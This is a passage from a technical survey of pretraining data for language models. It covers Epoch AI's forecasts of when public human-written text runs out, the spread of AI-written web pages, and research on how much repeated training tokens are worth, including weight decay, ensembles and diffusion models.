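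Much of the gain from repeating a small set may come from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, Olmo completed only 31% of its GPQA answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, and got 13% of all questions right. After 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, it completed 99% and got 40% right. Among completed answers, the two models were about equally accurate, at 43% and 41%. The first model's completed answers were probably to easier questions, though, so it may still have been worse at reasoning.

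Learning when to stop is part of learning the format of an answer, so it is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. In another experiment, models trained on traces with wrong final answers did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better, which also fits the hypothesis. The *s1* selection also included wrong answers, with only 54% correct.

More examples still helped when the traces came from a good teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues increased the number of mathematics examples from 400 to 1,600, training for 16 epochs each time. Average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Small and large reasoning sets may both succeed because a few hundred examples, repeated enough, can teach a model to write and complete long solutions, and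 further good examples can then improve those solutions. The experiments don't show that a small set would beat the largest ones in use. Olmo 3's developers trained on over 2 million examples for two epochs, about 80 times as much training as any model in the table received.

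## How much human-written text is there, and when could it run out?

Developers can pay people to write a few thousand instruction examples, but not a pretraining set. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would take a year to write 70 trillion words, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, made this calculation for Epoch AI, then estimated how long the text that people have already published will last. The argument that it will run out goes like this:

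1. Improving a model by scaling it up takes more text as well as more compute. Under the Chinchilla law, 100 times the compute calls for 10 times the tokens.
2. The largest training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the text on the web grows by at most about 10% a year.
3. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually use all the suitable public text, and text will then limit further scaling.

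A developer who has run out of text could still improve a model by making it larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. It would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute, and the gains would shrink for three to six years before levelling off.

### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

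Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so the team started by estimating the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and compared the share of RefinedWeb's pages that contain each one with the number of results Google reports for it. For example, if a word is on 1% of RefinedWeb's pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary search page shows counts about half as large as those from the programming interface the team used, so the median could be off by a factor of two.

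The table reconstructs the rest of the estimate from middle values.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | – |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 1.75 quadrillion bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | About 440 trillion tokens |
| Simulation that varies all three inputs | – | 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 to 2,100 trillion) |
| Share good enough to train on | 10 to 40% | About 100 trillion tokens |
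| Allowance for repetition | 2 to 5 times | About 300 trillion tokens |

The last figure is the effective stock, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. About a third of it is distinct text, and the rest accounts for training on the same text more than once. Experiments had suggested that repetition could be worth between 3 and 15 times as much data, but Villalobos and colleagues capped the multiplier at 5 because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes through the data.

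The share of text that is usable is also a matter of judgement. RefinedWeb's filters removed about 30% of its text, not counting duplicates. Another team got its best results by keeping only half of an already filtered and deduplicated set, which left 10% of the original. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable share at 10 to 40%, to cover such results.

Existing datasets suggest that this range may be too high. The same method gives about 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl's 75 billion different web addresses. If 20% of that is usable and 45% is English, Common Crawl should hold about 12 trillion usable English tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, which was designed to keep more of Common Crawl's English text than earlier datasets, has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real text. Better extraction would recover some of the difference.

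To check their figure for the size of the web, the team also estimated how much internet users write. Using statistics for the major platforms, they estimated that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled this estimate by the number of users in each earlier year and added up the years, which gave a total of 3,100 trillion. The total includes text on private platforms, so it is an upper limit for the public web.

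### What moves the date

The team measured demand for text using about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest training sets in early 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so using 300 trillion would require a 30-fold increase. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, that would take 3.9 years (ln 30 / ln 2.4), or until about the end of 2027. The team averaged this projection with one based on the growth of compute, which slows after about 2030. The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

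The next table repeats the simple calculation for other growth rates and stocks. The rates of 1.9 and 3.0 are the ends of the team's 95% interval for growth. The calculation holds each stock constant over time, since its growth makes little difference over a few years.

| Growth in dataset size per year | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
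| 2.4-fold | Mid-2026 | End of 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 3.0-fold | Early 2026 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |

If training sets keep growing at the central rate, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text changes the date it runs out by only 2.6 years, so uncertainty about the stock matters less than it may seem. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would last until 2032.

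Training past the Chinchilla point brings the date forward. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/r parameters, and the compute is C = 6D²/r. Rearranging gives

D = √(rC/6)

A model trained with 5 × 10^28 operations at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would use about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. Using five times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute multiplies the dataset size by √5, or about 2.2. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year take about 11 months to grow that much, so the stock would be fully used in 2027 instead of 2028. Multiplying the ratio by 100 makes the dataset ten times as large and moves the date to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought a factor of 5 was reasonable for the largest models, since developers usually overtrain smaller ones more heavily.

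Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* reaches a similar date with a shorter calculation. The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest training sets known in 2024. A model trained on all of it would also have 30 times the parameters, so it would need 900 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, reaching that level takes about five years.

A later forecast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, estimates that datasets grow 2.7-fold a year and says that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. But Epoch AI doesn't expect data as a whole to run out by 2030. Images, audio and video might expand the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves models enough to be worth the compute, and developers can also generate synthetic text.

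### Why the 2022 forecast was earlier

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They made one forecast by extrapolating past growth in dataset sizes and another from projected compute. Both gave median dates in 2024 for high-quality text, while the medians for low-quality text were 2032 and 2040, respectively. They stressed that the forecasts ignored possible advances in data efficiency, and in a poll, the team put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%.

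The 2022 forecast estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. RefinedWeb then showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. Counting more of the web as high-quality raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models could learn from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five, to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens.

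The 2022 forecast was right about demand. In 2024, the year when high-quality text was forecast to run out, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock of such text. The estimate of supply was too low because developers learned to use text that it had left out. The 2024 estimate could prove too low for a similar reason, but counting more of the indexed web as usable could increase the stock fivefold again only if nearly all of the indexed web turned out to be worth training on.

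### What developers have disclosed

The table lists some of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed since 2024, along with two smaller ones that show why the totals are hard to compare. Most of the figures up to February 2026 come from *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), which collects them from developers' announcements. Other sources include *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

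| Model | Date | Training tokens | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | No synthetic text from other language models |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 trillion | – |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects |
| Trinity Large | November 2025 | 17 trillion | Developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | About half is a mix of text and images |
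| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | – |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion | Main stage of 30 trillion uses only human-written text, some of it repeated |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | Over 15 trillion with other tokenizers |

None of these models used much more than a tenth of the effective stock. The two are comparable because both the stock and the training totals count repeated text. The largest disclosed training set grew from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 40 trillion within a year, and then disclosed sizes stopped rising. If the largest set had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's total, it would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026.

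This is evidence against the second premise, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, so a much larger run could have gone unreported. The pause may reflect a shortage of good text, or developers may have found better uses for their compute.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the clearest evidence of how much human text a company can gather. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, using no synthetic text and trying to remove AI-written pages. The model uses 35 billion parameters for each token, so it was trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter, 43 times the Chinchilla ratio. At the same ratio, training on 300 trillion tokens would take 100 times the compute. If its compute grew fourfold a year, Microsoft would reach that level in a little over three years, in late 2029.

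### Blocked sites, licences and books

Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text includes pages whose owners don't want developers to train on them. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to skip certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Microsoft AI says its crawler obeys these files. The company also excludes sites on a US government list of markets notorious for piracy.

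Blocking has to be very widespread to move the date much. If it removed a quarter of the usable text, the text would run out four months sooner at a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. Losing half would bring the date forward by about nine months.

Epoch AI argued in a 2024 analysis that copyright is unlikely to reduce the total amount of text available for training by much, because individual authors struggle to prove that a developer used their work, and large publishers can sell licences. The first reason would no longer hold if authors found an easy way to detect or block the use of their writing. The loss of quality could be more serious, because Epoch AI expects copyright restrictions to fall most heavily on books and reputable news outlets.

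AI companies were already licensing data when the 2024 forecast appeared. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) described companies such as OpenAI and Google as racing to secure data. Epoch AI's analysis lists OpenAI's agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media. DeepSeek trains its models on licensed data as well as public web pages, and Microsoft AI buys datasets from suppliers it doesn't name.

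Buying books adds good text, but not much. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare tokenizers, the average book had about 590,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens. At that length, a million books would provide 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 0.5% of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining run. Filling the whole run with books, using each book once, would take more than 200 million.

### Private messages and social media

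Far more text is beyond the reach of search engines. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total from a few large platforms. Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which the team put at roughly 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic, so if other sites hold text in proportion to their traffic, the total is about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation for Reddit gives only 140 trillion. The team averaged four such estimates to get 760 trillion tokens, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of ten.

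Messaging apps may hold even more text. In 2020, people sent about 100 billion messages a day through apps owned by Facebook, now Meta. The team counted this as 165 trillion tokens a year, although at their own rate of 0.8 words per token, the total would be about 260 trillion. Together, private platforms and messages might bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half.

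Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of the text in private messages and social media posts. People wrote the messages in confidence, and training on them would invite lawsuits. Competing companies each hold part of the text, so no single developer could easily combine it, and social media posts are probably less useful than web pages. Microsoft runs widely used email and office software, but it kept private customer data out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining except where users had opted in or an agreement allowed it.

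### Languages with less text

About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one group that studies languages online estimates that English makes up only 20% of web content. If that group is right and Common Crawl overrepresents English, Epoch AI's estimate of the amount of text on the web could be too low by a factor of 2.25. The missing text would all be in other languages, so it would be least useful to developers who mainly need English.

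Even a language with many speakers, such as Arabic, can have little usable text. Arabic makes up 0.6% of Common Crawl's pages, which would give it about 0.16 trillion of the archive's roughly 26 trillion usable tokens. Turki and colleagues' Arabic pool was similar in size, at roughly 0.1 trillion tokens, judging by how often they had to repeat the text they kept.

A quality filter that kept 10% of 0.16 trillion tokens would leave 16 billion, enough at the Chinchilla ratio to train a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Developers can partly offset the shortage by training one model on many languages, so that it can use what it learns from English text when it answers in Arabic.

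Chinese has far more text than Arabic, but a lot of everyday Chinese writing is probably inside closed apps such as WeChat. Even a crawler that covered the open web well would miss that text. Villalobos and colleagues also point out that most new internet users live outside Western countries, so if Google and Common Crawl cover those countries poorly, both may be missing much of the newest human writing.

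### Web pages written by AI

Some of the web's new text comes from language models rather than people. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 490,000 English pages that Common Crawl had collected between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a program that looks for patterns of wording more typical of language models than of people. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

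The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports that a detection program flagged 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release and 9.6% of all pages in a 2026 sample. The program also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably mostly by mistake. If it still flags 1% of older pages, the figures imply that only about a quarter of the pages in the 2026 sample were published after ChatGPT's release, and that the rest are almost all human writing.

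AI text is much more common on some kinds of site than others. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu or .gov pages. The last figure is no higher than the detection program's apparent error rate, so university and government pages may still contain very little AI text.

AI-generated text on the web has little effect on when human-written text runs out. If the web grows by 10% a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, and 35% of the new text comes from AI, human-written text grows by 6.5% a year. After four years, the stock of human-written text is 29% larger instead of 46%, so it runs out about two months sooner.

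The larger problem is separating human text from AI text. AI-written pages are usually grammatical, so the standard cleaning rules don't remove them, and a developer who wants only human writing needs a detector, which will also make mistakes. Not every developer wants to remove AI text, and many add it on purpose. But models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can produce more uniform and less realistic text, and mixing in human text reduces this problem. Developers can get human text about older subjects from pages published before 2022, but pages about recent events all date from a period when AI text is common.

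## How much is a repeated token worth?

About two-thirds of Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is an allowance for training on the same text more than once. A developer with no new text left can always run another epoch. This takes as much compute as training on the same amount of new text, but the model learns less from it. How much less depends on how many epochs came before, how large the model is and how the developer trains it.

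### Effective data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison at equal compute, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion tokens once. Repeating data for up to about four epochs also made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

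The team then adapted the Chinchilla formula. In place of the number of training tokens, they put the number of new tokens that would have the same effect:

effective data = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant the team estimated at about 15. They assumed that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, about 15/16 when R* is 15. With four epochs, R is 3, so the dataset counts as 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7, times its size.

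| Epochs | Worth in epochs of new text | Worth of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |

The total cannot exceed 16, however long training lasts. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could multiply the stock by at most five. By this formula, a fivefold increase takes a little under six epochs.

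Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using computer code to compensate for the shortage of text. Python could make up half of the training data without lowering scores on the language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four epochs, which would provide eight times as many training tokens as the original text contains.

### When another epoch does harm

In the effective-data formula, an extra epoch always helps at least a little. In practice, the loss on held-out text eventually rises because the model overfits, meaning it starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in their experiments, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, but they expected better training settings to prevent it and left it out of the formula.

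The formula also can't produce a loss higher than that of a single pass over the same text. But *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares many of its repeated runs with single-pass results, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

Lovelace and colleagues handle overfitting with a separate penalty. They count every repeated token as if it were new in the Chinchilla formula, then add to the loss

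P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 with ordinary training settings. A model with as many parameters as unique tokens, trained for five epochs, gets a penalty of 0.023 × 4 × 1, or about 0.09. Doubling the model's size or halving the text doubles the penalty.

They fitted this to models with up to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. Among the runs that repeated data, the formula with this penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants explained over 99%. In that version the penalty grows roughly as R^1.7, so each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the last.

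A formula that fits past runs well can still lead to a poor choice of model size or number of epochs, so the team also tested the choices each formula produced. They set a limit of 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 operations, calculated the best model size and number of epochs under each formula, and trained all three models. The table splits each predicted loss into its parts, using the constants from the four-constant version. Every prediction also includes 1.84 for the unpredictability of the text.

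| Formula | Model and epochs | Model too small | Too few training tokens | Repetition penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new | 280 million, 12 epochs | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3.19 | 3.23 |
| Effective data | 500 million, 7 epochs | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 3.15 | 3.17 |
| Added penalty | 700 million, 5 epochs | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.14 | 3.13 |

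The largest model was trained on less than half as many tokens as the smallest, counting repeats, yet it had the lowest loss. Its perplexity was 22.9, against 25.3. It also did best on 19 downstream tasks.

### How many epochs until a repeat is worth half?

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. For each model size, they recorded how the loss falls as a single pass gets longer, which let them look up how much new text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. Suppose a model goes through 100 million tokens four times and ends with the loss that 355 million new tokens would have given. The first pass accounts for 100 million of those, so the 300 million repeated tokens were equivalent to 255 million new ones, an average of 0.85 of a new token each.

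They did this for models with 23 to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. Tokens in the second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token at every training length. After that the value fell, and it fell fastest in short training runs. The average repeated token was worth half a new one after approximately

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is 2.05, so the half-value point is about 5.5 epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it is 2.7 × 3.93, or about 10.6. Longer training tolerates more epochs because there is more unique text for each parameter, which makes memorising it harder.

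The effective-data formula gives repeated tokens a much higher value. With R* at 15, the average repeated token is worth more than half a new one until about the 25th epoch. Some of the difference may come from training settings, since Chai and Xiong used none of the usual protections against overfitting.

Their figures are more consistent with Epoch AI's allowance for repetition. At the half-value point, the whole dataset counts as about 3.3 times its size at 20 tokens per parameter and 5.8 times at 300. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a ratio of 860 tokens per parameter, well beyond the ratios the two researchers tested. If the formula held at that ratio, the half-value point would be about 14 epochs.

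Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are more pessimistic about repeating data for large models. They keep the effective-data formula but let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters, 4 for 600 million and 2 for 3 billion. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 600 million parameters. If it is right, a dataset could never be worth more than about three times its size to the 3-billion-parameter model, however often it was repeated. They conclude that four epochs is a good rule only for models of around 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and that bigger models or longer training call for fewer.

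Qin and colleagues find that repeats lose value as tokens per parameter increase, while Chai and Xiong find the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method, which is to infer the value of a repeat by working backwards from a fitted loss formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the number of tokens. When Chai and Xiong applied this method to their own results, the trend they had measured disappeared. Their direct measurements are better evidence on this point, although they come from even smaller models.

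### Should a larger model get fewer epochs?

Published advice on model size seems contradictory. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend smaller models and more epochs when text is scarce, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Others have reported that repetition harms larger models more than smaller ones.

Lovelace and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2023 paper to the constants it used for single-pass training. Muennighoff and colleagues took those constants from DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, but they explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass losses. Constants fitted to the team's own runs explain 99%, and with these the effective-data formula also favours larger models.

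However, Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations, a model with about 6.3 billion parameters trained for 10 epochs beat one with 8.7 billion trained for 7. New constants don't explain this result, because the simplest penalty would barely distinguish the two runs, whose values of R × N/U are 2.2 and 2.1.

For the wider contradiction, Chai and Xiong propose asking what each experiment held fixed as its models grew. They found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with training on the same number of new tokens, is nearly proportional to R × N/U. This is the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues use. If the amount of unique text stays the same, a larger model increases N/U and overfits sooner. If the text grows along with the model, N/U stays the same and so should the best number of epochs. They tested this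 in three ways:

| Held fixed | Model sizes | Result as the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| Unique text, at 1 billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to about 4 |
| Unique text per parameter, at 2.5 tokens | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number stays near 4 for web pages and falls from 3.1 to 2.5 for code |
| Training tokens per parameter, at 20, with half from text used eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Extra loss falls by a third for web pages and a fifth for code |

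The extra loss fell in the third test partly because token embeddings count as parameters. Embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model, so the total number of parameters grew more slowly than the text.

A developer who moves to a larger model should therefore train for fewer epochs if the amount of text stays the same, but can keep the number of epochs roughly unchanged if the text grows in proportion to the model.

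Chai and Xiong calculate that, for a fixed amount of text, model size and epochs should grow together up to a point. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and within the range they studied, more compute than that makes the model worse. Lovelace and colleagues got good results with much larger models, but these had fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter (1.8 for their 700-million-parameter model), which is outside the range Chai and Xiong studied.

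### Which text to repeat, and in what order

Two runs with the same model, text and number of epochs can end with different losses if they repeat the text in a different order. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each section several times before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole dataset several times. Shuffling the sections within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

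Predictable text loses its value sooner when repeated. After 16 epochs on computer code, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it hadn't risen at all. Splitting words into tokens differently each time helped at 8 and 16 epochs, but made the model slightly worse at 4 or fewer.

Developers can also usefully repeat scarce text many more times when they mix it with plenty of new text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models with up to 805 million parameters, many of them on a small German dataset mixed with English text that never repeated. The loss on German was often lowest when the model went through the German text 15 to 20 times. Results were similar for French, Swahili and mathematical web pages. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner but reached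 a lower loss first. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the mix was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

This matters for languages such as Arabic, where a strict quality filter forced Turki and colleagues to use the same text ten times. Ten repetitions would be risky for a model trained only on Arabic, but they may do little harm in a multilingual model.

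### Stronger weight decay

Overfitting depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep moving it away from zero, so it is harder for the model to memorise single passages. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team tuned the number of epochs. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with that change the loss kept falling as the models grew. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary method would have done with 2.1 times as much text.

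Stronger weight decay adds almost no compute to a training step, but the benefit comes from training a much larger model than is usual for the amount of text. Kim and colleagues trained such a model on 200 million tokens for 8 epochs, which takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. A Chinchilla-style model for the same amount of text would have 10 million parameters and need roughly a thousandth as many operations. The large model has seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, a developer with 10 trillion tokens would train a model with 70 trillion parameters.

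Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70% but increased the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, their formula predicts that the higher setting gives better results above about 3 × 10^18 operations. In a test at 10^19 operations, the higher setting lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

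The best setting therefore changes with the size of the run. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens, keeping weight decay fixed at 0.1 and choosing model sizes and epochs by the method of Lovelace and colleagues. The loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 operations, then rose as they used more. From smaller runs, they fitted a rule that increases weight decay with model size and epochs and decreases it with the amount of unique text. The rule lowered the loss considerably, but at the largest compute budgets a single model's loss still began to rise.

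### Ensembles and distillation

Instead of training one larger model, a developer can train several from different random starts and average their predictions. This is called an ensemble. Each member tends to learn somewhat different patterns from the same text, and adding members usually reduces overfitting.

Kim and colleagues estimated that a single model trained on their 200 million tokens could not get below a loss of 3.43 at any size. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than that. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the result of the ordinary method when that method was given 3.75 times as much text. The team's higher figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models.

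An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to train and to run as one of its members. Distillation, which means training a model to imitate another, removes most of the compute needed to run the ensemble, though the developer still has to train every member first. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. By the team's calculation, the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

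More surprisingly, a model that learned from the output of a single model of its own size reached 3.43. Keeping the real text in the training data avoided the harm that training on model output usually causes.

The same team tried ensembles when further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens available averaged 39.2%. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because the single copy was trained with its original developers' settings. Better settings alone had raised the score of a model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

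Baron and colleagues worked out when an ensemble is a better use of compute than a larger model or more epochs. With their weight decay rule and ensembles together, the loss on 100 million tokens fell to 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20. A second member becomes worthwhile at approximately

1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 operations

which is 2 × 10^19 for 100 million unique tokens. Ten times as much text raises this threshold about 80-fold. For 10 trillion tokens it would be 7 × 10^28 operations, around 10,000 times what Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. The team never trained on more than 400 million unique tokens, so that figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that ensembles will be useful for small, specialised collections long before they help anyone training on most of the web.

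*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to train the ensemble's members. Its method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during a single run and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. The method then uses held-out text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble.

The test used a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens. An ordinary ensemble of eight models needed 256 epochs in total, and the new method reached the same loss in 56, or 67 when limited to eight copies. After 960 epochs, the new method did as well as a standard model would have done with 12.9 times as much text. The ordinary ensemble already reached about 10 times, so most of that gain isn't specific to the new method. Training for 960 epochs takes roughly 10^21 operations. The best ensemble from a 256-epoch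 run used 128 copies, all of which have to process every token when the model is in use. Ensembles of 16 to 64 copies were only slightly worse.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. Because different tokens are hidden in every epoch, the same passage gives the model a new prediction task each time.

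Earlier studies found that in single-pass training, diffusion models could need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary (autoregressive) models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two when text is scarce. On 100 million unique tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. For the diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as new text for about 100 epochs. The fitted R* was around 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary models.

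To find out why, the team trained ordinary models to predict the tokens of each passage in several different orders. With 16 orders, their loss came close to that of the diffusion models. Simpler changes, such as hiding some of the input, didn't help.

Diffusion needed about 5 × 10^19 operations to overtake ordinary training on 100 million unique tokens. This threshold grew as the number of unique tokens raised to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text would require about 150 times as much compute.

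These experiments trained both kinds of model with the usual weight decay of 0.1, which is far too low for so many epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with stronger weight decay. The losses are for models with 257 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
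| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, diffusion lost its advantage and the ordinary model had a small lead. That lead doesn't prove the ordinary model is better, because the diffusion model's loss was measured only as an upper limit. The two kinds of model also performed about equally at the other two sizes the team tried. Diffusion therefore seems to have done better in the earlier comparison mostly because the ordinary models were overfitting.

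Hiding tokens can still help when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both in the original text and in a copy with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and they estimate that the benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Each training step processes the text twice, but the finished model takes no more compute to run.

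## Does filtered text still beat the raw crawl as compute grows?

A strict filter keeps better tokens but fewer of them, so a long training run has to repeat them more often. A run of T tokens takes T/(fP) epochs if the filter keeps a fraction f of a pool of P tokens. The table applies this formula to the 240-trillion-token DCLM-Pool. RefinedWeb's rules keep about 13% of the pool, and DCLM-Baseline's stricter filter keeps 3.8 trillion tokens.

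| Training tokens | DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules | Raw pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 8 epochs | 1 epoch | 0.1 epochs |
| 300 trillion | 79 epochs | 10 epochs | 1.3 epochs |
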